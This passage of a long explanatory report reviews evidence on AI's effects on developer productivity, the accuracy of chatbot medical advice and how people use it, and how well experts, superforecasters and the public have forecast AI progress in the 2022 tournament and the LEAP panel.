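The results from trivial tasks only partly apply to long ones. A prompt for a long job needn't take much longer to write than one for a short job, so the time spent writing prompts, which was the main drawback in Yu's experiments, matters less as jobs grow. Checking usually takes longer when there is more to check, which may be why AI could still slow people down on two-hour tasks in 2025. People misjudged the time saved in the same direction in both sets of experiments, but neither set gives a saving that would apply to other work. Yu and colleagues leave open how complex a task must be before AI really saves time.

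The only thing Yu's participants judged well was how long the work would take them without AI. People may also lose this ability for jobs that take experts days, since someone who has used AI for every such job in the past year has no recent experience of doing one alone.

### What newer tools changed

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were adopting coding agents, which can carry out multiple steps on their own. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less. Neither result is statistically significant, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the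 second.

The true saving was probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although the drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed much of the work where developers expected AI to help most. Those expectations could be wrong, as they were in 2025, but the researchers think it likely that AI was saving developers more time by early 2026. They call their data only very weak evidence of the size of the saving.

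The same problem may have affected the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had also held back important or daunting tasks, and thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later.

METR has tried other methods, with less certain results. In one analysis, an AI model estimated that the work seven METR staff did with the coding agent Claude Code would have taken them about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI (METR, 2026). METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit, partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise skip. The figures also cover only part of the working day. If AI makes someone four times as fast for half the day and no faster for the rest, that person gets 2.5 times as much done. The employee with the highest figure usually had more than two agents running at once,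 which METR's one-task-at-a-time trials could miss.

People can also work faster with AI without producing proportionally more value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of days, even though the project barely needs it. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR was also able to inspect public work by two of the seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains.

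Reported time savings can fall while the tools improve. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Coding models did not get worse over that period, so the drop may reflect higher standards, a different mix of respondents or more time spent correcting AI's output.

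Workers who correctly estimate their own time savings can also overestimate their team's. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but that colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision.

Evidence from inside one AI company suggests a larger gain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic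 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

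## Medical advice from chatbots

In a survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 84% of AI experts but only 44% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. Yet many Americans already ask chatbots medical questions, and most of those who do are satisfied with the answers. People may therefore trust the individual answers they get too much, even while they underestimate the models' medical knowledge.

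*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, based on a June survey of 3,488 adults. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those who use chatbots for health, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% called it somewhat helpful. Regular use seems to have grown. KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults use chatbots for health information at least monthly, compared with about one in six in 2024.

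To some extent, the skeptics and the users are different people. Among adults who are more concerned than excited about AI, 21% use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care, who presumably have the fewest chances to check an answer with a doctor. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that people in experiments say they would follow a chatbot's advice less than a physician's, and that they trust a physician less if the physician uses AI. But these are stated intentions, and people may act differently when, for example, they have a sick child at night.

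### Comparisons with physicians

Brodeur and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, on cases from a Boston emergency department. Two attending physicians diagnosed the same cases, and two others graded all the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI (Fortune, 2026). The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). M3 Global Research reports that there were 76 patients, so the gap is only about nine patients.

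Newer models have done better than doctors on simulated consultations, where they had to ask for the information they needed. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) used 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Eight physicians, three still in training, gave 240 responses. The table shows how often the first diagnosis matched the reference answer, how often it matched that answer or a listed alternative, and how highly physician reviewers rated the proposed tests and treatment.

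| | First diagnosis correct | Correct or a listed alternative | Tests (0–100) | Treatment (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 82.0% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

All four models beat the physicians on the first diagnosis, but two fell behind when the alternatives listed in the reference answer also counted as correct. Many of the physicians' diagnoses that had been marked wrong were therefore among those alternatives. The models' lead on tests and treatment is harder to dismiss. Reviewers rated 26% of the physicians' treatment plans poor or very poor, compared with 5% of Claude's.

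Most of the researchers work for the maker of Doctorina, a medical chatbot that got 82% of first diagnoses right. They had no obvious reason to inflate its rivals' scores, but low scores for the physicians would make every AI system look better. Reviewers also graded the four models separately from the physicians, so small differences between the two groups are unreliable.

In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), by contrast, resident physicians outperformed AI models. Both questioned the same simulated patient, for up to 20 turns, on 60 difficult cases. The residents reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases, compared with 27% for the models, and needed fewer questions. The harder cases and the choice of models may explain some of the contrast with Nkansah's results. Marc Succi and colleagues at Mass General Brigham also found that chatbots struggle to list the possible causes of a patient's symptoms,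 although most improved once they had lab results and imaging (Fierce Healthcare, *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*).

The best current models probably match or beat ordinary primary-care doctors on written cases that contain the necessary facts. It is less clear whether they can get those facts from a patient as well as a doctor can. None of these tests included a physical examination, which a chatbot can't perform.

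### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people use a chatbot to reach their own conclusions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

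Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults played the patient in one or two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any help they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group produced 600 responses, and a response counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

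Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of its responses.

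The participants weren't really ill and earned only £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. But the control group had the same incentives and still did better. A bigger limitation is that all three models are now well out of date. Bean and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound and leave open whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap.

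### How the right answer gets lost

In the Oxford experiment, the chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they read the full scenario, and in about 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants wrote down a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of conversations. The drop between the chatbots' replies and the participants' answers was therefore larger than the drop between the full-scenario test and the conversations.

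The first problem is that users often leave out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Someone without medical training often can't tell which details matter, and some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

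When a patient leaves out important facts, a doctor would ask for them, but chatbots often give advice first. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent vague opening messages to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In one of their four cases, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, but doesn't mention having diabetes and skipping an insulin dose. These facts suggest a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. All three models began with self-care advice, and none asked about long-term illness or medication. Across the four cases, 9 of 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question.

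A short instruction to ask about urgency first reduced that number to zero, so the models could hold back when told to. But even with that instruction, only one of the three asked about illness or medication in the vomiting case. Hua and colleagues ran each case only once per model. Early advice also isn't always harmful, and the models usually corrected a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep instead of seeking care, once the patient mentioned it. The danger is greatest for someone who closes the chat after reading the reassuring first lines.

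Wording can also change the advice. Two participants in the Oxford study described the same kind of brain bleed in similar terms, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces the second participant's message, which described the headache as sudden and the worst ever. A doctor would ask about those features, but a patient may not know to mention them.

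The user then has to choose among several answers. The chatbots in the Oxford study suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' judgment added very little. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

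### Whether readers can spot bad advice

Those choices are the best large-scale evidence here that people struggle to tell good medical suggestions from bad ones. Studies that directly compare lay and expert judgments are much smaller. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbot answers to patients' questions. The physicians clearly rated some models above others, but the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. For Gemini, though, laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians rated more accurate.

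Ten young and mostly well-educated Europeans can't represent the public. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an earlier test by Zada and colleagues, in which experts and non-experts agreed on only 34% of 94 answers from ChatGPT-4.0. That test suggests the same difficulty, but it used an old model and deliberately incomplete questions.

Medical training only partly protects people from relying on a chatbot's wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 decisions with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. The model improved their accuracy overall, but they also relied on some of its wrong answers. Laypeople are unlikely to avoid a mistake that doctors make in their own field.

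High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of good advice. Most minor illnesses get better whatever the patient does, so someone who followed poor advice may still remember it as helpful. The models also tend to guess on hard factual questions, which adds to the problem.

### Newer models and better interviews

Some of these losses look fixable. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 Fitbit users who described their own symptoms to a Google chatbot. They were randomly assigned to an ordinary conversation led by the user or to one of four versions in which the AI asked for more information first. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate. A response counted as accurate if the AI's top five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant later reported getting from a health professional.

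For 517 participants, clinicians also listed possible diagnoses from the same conversations. The AI's lists contained the reported diagnosis significantly more often. This comparison favors the AI somewhat, since the clinicians had to work from its questions instead of asking their own. The reported diagnoses may also have been wrong.

*SymptomAI* doesn't overturn the Oxford result, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list, not what participants concluded from it. A person with the right condition third on a list of five still has to decide what to do. Longer interviews may also put people off. Only about a third of the 40,000 users who enrolled completed a conversation, though the rest may have dropped out for other reasons.

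Another Google experiment, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), tested chatbots designed to prepare patients for a doctor's appointment. A doctor still makes the final judgment, so the patient doesn't have to pick the right answer from a list. The researchers offered 5,960 US adults either a plain chatbot or one of two preparation chatbots. Clinicians rated the preparation chatbots' conversations as more thorough and about equally safe, and users of those chatbots more often felt ready for the visit.

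Researchers disagree about how often newer chatbots miss emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) attribute these errors to the test, which forced the chatbot to pick one of four options and kept it from asking questions. They tested five newer models themselves, sometimes using messages written the way patients write.

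The objection is reasonable, but simulated patients can behave differently from real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with AI models playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Scores with simulated patients also showed no relationship to which scenarios real people found hard. This is a reason to doubt how far the results of Nkansah and colleagues and of *MedRoundsQA* apply to sick people using a chatbot.

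### Calibrated beliefs about the model and its user

When a common complaint is described fully and accurately, it is reasonable to give a leading chatbot at least a 90% chance of naming a relevant condition. Models from 2024 already reached that rate in the Oxford scenarios, and their successors are probably no worse. Chatbots' advice about what to do next deserves much less confidence, because the same 2024 models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. Public doubts about AI's medical knowledge therefore look excessive, but doubts about its judgments of urgency do not.

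For a person who describes symptoms briefly and picks an explanation from the chatbot's reply, the Oxford figure of about one in three is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of being right. Better models and more complete descriptions justify a higher estimate, though the experiment doesn't show how much higher. Reports that a chatbot outperforms doctors don't show that a person's own conclusion after using it is equally reliable.

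The 15% of Americans who use chatbots to decide whether to see a doctor are the most exposed to this mistake. Participants in the Oxford study tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were, with or without a chatbot. An unnecessary appointment usually does less harm than a missed emergency, so a chatbot's advice to seek care deserves more weight than its reassurance.

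## The 2022 forecasting tournament and its results

Few groups have made dated forecasts about AI that are old enough to score. The main exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, ending about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts.

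### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for further debate, after which everyone submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments.

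Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views on long-run threats to humanity.

The institute also surveyed college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. This survey included only some of the tournament's questions and didn't ask people for their reasons, according to a summary that Williams wrote with the institute. The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

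### Four results on AI

Four of the resolved questions concerned tests that AI systems went on to do unexpectedly well on.

- MATH is a set of free-response problems from contests for strong high school students.
- MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from high school to professional level.
- QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.
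- The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for high school students. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written just before the July 2025 contest, notes that no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score.

The table's first two columns of figures show the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The last two show the squared error, which is (1 − p)² because each probability p is treated as a yes-or-no forecast of an event that occurred.

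| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' squared error | Experts' squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The averages in the last two columns are Brier scores. Someone who forecast 50% on every question would have scored 0.25, much better than either group.

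That comparison is harsh, though, because the participants had predicted a score or a year with a range around it, rather than answering yes-or-no questions about these exact scores. The 9.3% for MATH is presumably the chance they gave to a score at least as high as the real one, so the result itself set the threshold between yes and no. If forecasters are calibrated, results fall equally often in each tenth of their ranges. The probability in the table would then be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%, and the average squared error would be about 0.33, which is worse than the score for always saying 50%. The experts' 0.58 is still poor by that standard, but not as bad as it first looks.

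The timing of one paper explains much of the trouble with the MATH forecasts. The best published model scored about 7% when the benchmark appeared in January 2021, and the record was still about 7% in June 2022. Then, on June 29, a paper introduced Minerva, which scored 50%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the superforecasters' first forecasts, made at about that time, gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts considerably in later rounds. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, but this may be only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

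The Olympiad result was the bigger surprise, even for people who had thought about it a lot. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had long argued about how abruptly AI would improve, and a disagreement between them led to the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. According to its description, Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano's figure is close to the tournament experts' 8.6%.

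### Four related questions

Faster progress in language models could have caused all four surprises, and a good forecaster can score very badly when outcomes share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that language models will improve fast enough to pass four tests, and that otherwise they will fail all four. A forecaster who correctly gives each test a 10% chance of being passed will get a Brier score of 0.81 one time in ten.

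The next table applies this to the actual scores and shows how often a calibrated forecaster would do at least as badly by chance. The calculation accounts for the dividing lines being set by the results.

| | If the four questions were independent | If they rose and fell together |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' 0.82 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| Experts' 0.58 | about 1 in 20 | about 1 in 4 |

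Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives one in 32,000, but that figure would be right only if someone had picked the four target scores in advance. The true probability is somewhere between the two columns, because the questions were related but not identical. MATH and the Olympiad both test competition mathematics, but a model can read long passages well and still fail at olympiad geometry. Bad luck could therefore explain the experts' record on AI, but it is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' record.

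An earlier contest makes bad luck a less convincing explanation for the low forecasts. In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra and Piper, 2023) reports that the forecasters expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be about 13%, and it was 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was 68%. At least one XPT participant had read about this failure and cited it as a warning not to underestimate progress, but the superforecasters' final forecasts were still too low. However, both contests covered the same years of unusually fast improvement in language models, so their results aren't fully independent.

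More accurate forecasts were possible with what people knew in 2022. That July, Steinhardt published predictions of the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, both close to the middle. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about as accurate. Two questions are too few to establish that anyone is calibrated, but the results are some evidence that the scores could have been predicted.

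### What the public's score shows

The college graduates' accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant, comparable to the gap between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. This is good evidence that well-educated people who answer a survey predict world events less accurately than specialists and practiced forecasters who work on the questions for months.

This score is weak evidence about AI because it pools all the subjects. The public could have earned it whether they doubted AI too much or expected far too much from it. The graduates could have beaten the superforecasters on AI. Many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so a person who gives everything a 50% chance would do badly overall. On the four AI results, the same person would have beaten the superforecasters, with a score of 0.25 to their 0.82. People who overstate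 the chance of every dramatic event would therefore look right about AI just because of that habit.

Other answers from the graduates suggest that many of them had trouble with this kind of question. Their median forecast for human extinction was the year 2500, compared with the year 15,000 for the superforecasters, and their median forecast for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion more people will be born in about 70 years, well before 2500. The two medians can come from different people, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but it seems unlikely that most of the graduates did this calculation.

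The sample was also better educated than the general public and only partly American. To learn whether ordinary adults underrated AI in 2022, researchers would need those adults' answers to the AI questions alone.

### Simple trends and climate technology

Taken individually, neither the superforecasters nor the experts beat either of two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Both formulas had an advantage because the tournament asked about many things that change slowly and many unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

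This result also covers all subjects, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have forecast AI well. On June 28, 2022, the best published score on MATH had been flat for 17 months, and a straight line would have predicted about 7% for 2024. Two days later, a line from the first score to Minerva's would have risen by about 2.5 percentage points a month. It would have predicted 80% for June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%, and 100% by early 2024. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked about the start of 2025, when the best score was 94.8%. The second line was too steep but much more useful than the first. A trend in AI benchmarks can therefore depend heavily on whether the latest paper is included, and someone still has to choose what to extrapolate.

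On climate technology the participants made the opposite mistake. The table compares their median forecasts for 2024 with what happened.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Here the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, so they were more accurate when a technology moved quickly and less accurate when it moved slowly. Their better scores on AI may reflect real knowledge of the subject, but specialists who are optimistic about their own fields would produce the same pattern.

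Forecasters haven't underestimated everything about AI, either. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed 69 resolved questions from an earlier contest. The forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and the number of research papers, but showed no bias overall. The four surprises in the XPT all came from tests with right answers, so they don't show that the participants would have underestimated AI's effects on work or the economy.

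### Whether to defer to experts

People who doubt AI are often told to listen to the experts, which in 2022 would have improved their forecasts about AI only a little. Someone who switched from the superforecasters' view of the Olympiad to the experts' view would have gone from 2.3% to 8.6%, and would still have been astonished in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports overall parity between the two groups across all subjects, and a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups.

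How experts give their opinions also matters. Steinhardt recalls that the AI researchers he had talked to informally before mid-2022 underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did. Experts who made formal forecasts in the XPT, with some money at stake, did better than the superforecasters. Steinhardt suggests that the formal forecasts were better partly because experts put more effort into them, though the experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be the better ones. If he is right, a researcher's offhand remark in an interview deserves less weight than the same researcher's formal forecast.

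Some experts know things that their public forecasts leave out. An XPT participant commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the model's release. Skipping it was honest, but it removed one of the best-informed people from the average.

Discussion with good generalists doesn't always improve experts' forecasts. The XPT also asked how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2030, and both the experts and the superforecasters ended up at roughly $100 million to $180 million. According to a reader who looked up the details in the tournament report, the experts had started out much higher and came down after talking to the superforecasters. In 2023 Cotra called the final forecasts a massive underestimate and expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025.

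Accuracy on near-term questions is also a poor guide to whose long-term views to trust. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. Being right about MATH is some reason to trust a person's forecasts of next year's benchmarks, but hardly any reason to trust their view of whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

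It is better to use the median of many written forecasts, and to favor groups that have done well on recent questions of the same kind, than to defer to experts in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. A group that forecasts one kind of question well may still do poorly on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that, in a survey about 2025, a group of mostly junior AI professionals predicted most benchmark scores well but expected only about half the revenue that leading AI companies earned.

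## Public, expert and superforecaster predictions since 2025

Since June 2025, LEAP has regularly asked experts, superforecasters and members of the US public the same dated questions about AI. In the first three rounds, the public usually expected less progress than the experts did. Early results suggest that both groups underestimated how well AI would perform in tests.

### Who is on the panel

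*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves of a forecasting survey. The 339 experts who took part were 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each wave has five or six questions. Respondents get background data and the exact rule for settling each question, and the most accurate can win prizes. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29.

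Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the researchers' lists completed a survey. Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about advanced AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the overall results hardly changed.

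The public sample is mostly people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. Murphy and colleagues recruited extra Republicans over 50 and people with only a high school education, then weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party.

Weighting can't remove the differences between people who keep signing up for forecasting studies and people who never would. Those who sign up probably know more about AI and use it more, and heavy users in the YouGov poll rated AI more highly. The sample therefore probably makes the public look closer to the experts than it is. This bias may be small, though. Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not systematically expect more or less progress than those who had not.

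### How large the gap is

Murphy and colleagues compared the experts with the public on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more progress in AI. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of them, more in 21% and about the same in 9%.

The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, because many questions asked for low, middle and high estimates for several years. A question about drugs discovered with AI supplied nine of them. The public's forecasts were higher on four of those, lower on three and about the same on two. Someone who expects little from AI in one year will usually expect little in the next, so the 68 forecasts provide much less evidence than 68 independent comparisons would. With so many respondents, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

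Murphy and colleagues measured the gap by, in effect, pairing every expert with every member of the public. They took the share of pairs in which the expert predicted faster progress and subtracted the share in which the member of the public did. The difference averaged 16 percentage points. Ignoring ties, the expert predicted faster progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public did in 42%. These figures use unweighted answers, so they describe engaged survey takers more than the population.

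Experts and superforecasters were closer still, with no clear difference between their forecasts in 69% of cases. Where they did differ, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. Murphy and colleagues found no sign of economists' reputed skepticism about AI. Of 408 comparisons between experts in different fields, 7.8% showed a significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But each field had few respondents, so the comparisons could easily have missed modest differences.

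The experts were also skeptical of AI companies' boldest predictions. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Most of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress. In 2025, most of these experts therefore agreed with members of the public who think company leaders exaggerate the pace of AI progress.

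An earlier study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), also found that experts rated most AI developments as more likely than the public did. But the experts' answers varied more across topics, and they rated some developments as much less likely than the public did. The study warns against treating the experts' estimates as the truth, because experts typically forecast only slightly better than other people.

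Each person's own range of plausible answers accounted for 49% of the total variation in forecasts among experts and 37% among the public, with the rest coming from disagreement between people. The public's lower share could mean that its members gave narrower ranges or that they disagreed more, and the percentages alone don't show which. Ranges that are too narrow are poorly calibrated even if the middle estimates are good, because too many outcomes fall outside them.

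### Where the groups agree and where they differ

The table shows median forecasts from three waves. The drug forecast comes from Murphy and colleagues, the next two from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the last from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
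| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 from drugs discovered with AI | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| Worldwide capacity of large data centers, end of 2030 | 83 GW | 92 GW | 86 GW |
| Year by which three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 35% | 62% | 70% |

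The groups agreed most about data center capacity. Each group's median forecast is more than double the 2024 capacity of 36 gigawatts and falls within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. Construction plans and official projections probably helped the groups reach similar numbers. They agreed less about AI's electricity use. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1%, while superforecasters expected less.

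The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made in August and September 2025 by 1,022 members of the public, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2027, compared with the experts' 1.6%. The two groups' median forecasts for 2030 did not differ significantly, but for 2040 the experts' median was much higher. The experts' medians imply a roughly sixteenfold increase between 2027 and 2040, while the public's imply a sixfold one.

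The experts may have known better how long a drug takes to reach the market, which would lower their first forecast without lowering their last one. If so, the public overrated AI's effect in the short run and underrated its growth afterward. But the superforecasters' 45% is further above the experts' forecast than the experts' is above the public's, so even well-informed people have little idea what the right number is.

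The experts also expected AI to spread further through science than the public did. They predicted that in 2030 AI would feature in 32% of physics papers and 37% of papers in both materials science and medicine, up from about 3% across these fields in 2022. The public predicted 27%, 30% and 30%. Murphy and colleagues say the public predicted two thirds as much diffusion as the experts, but in these three fields the public's figures are about four fifths of the experts'. Both groups expected roughly a tenfold increase, which seems more important than the difference between them.

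The public sometimes predicts earlier dates than experts and superforecasters do. Its date for tiny companies worth $10 billion was one year earlier than the experts' and two years earlier than the superforecasters'. This question depends on stock market and investor enthusiasm as well as on what AI can do, so someone who thinks AI is overhyped could predict an early date without contradiction.

As the bottom row of the table shows, LEAP's public thought a major AI-driven disaster much less likely than the other groups did. This may be surprising, because so many Americans tell pollsters that they distrust AI. The threshold for such a disaster is fairly low for a period of about 25 years. Forecasters most often pointed to AI errors in critical infrastructure and to cyberattacks, neither of which requires superhuman AI. People who think AI is weak may expect both fewer disasters and fewer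 cures from it, in which case they would be underestimating its dangers and its benefits for the same reason.

The groups largely agreed on some questions about relationships and life satisfaction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about two thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of superforecasters. In its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, most groups expected average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only from 5.4 to between 5.5 and 5.6 out of 10 by 2040, however fast AI improved.

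### Expected impact by 2040

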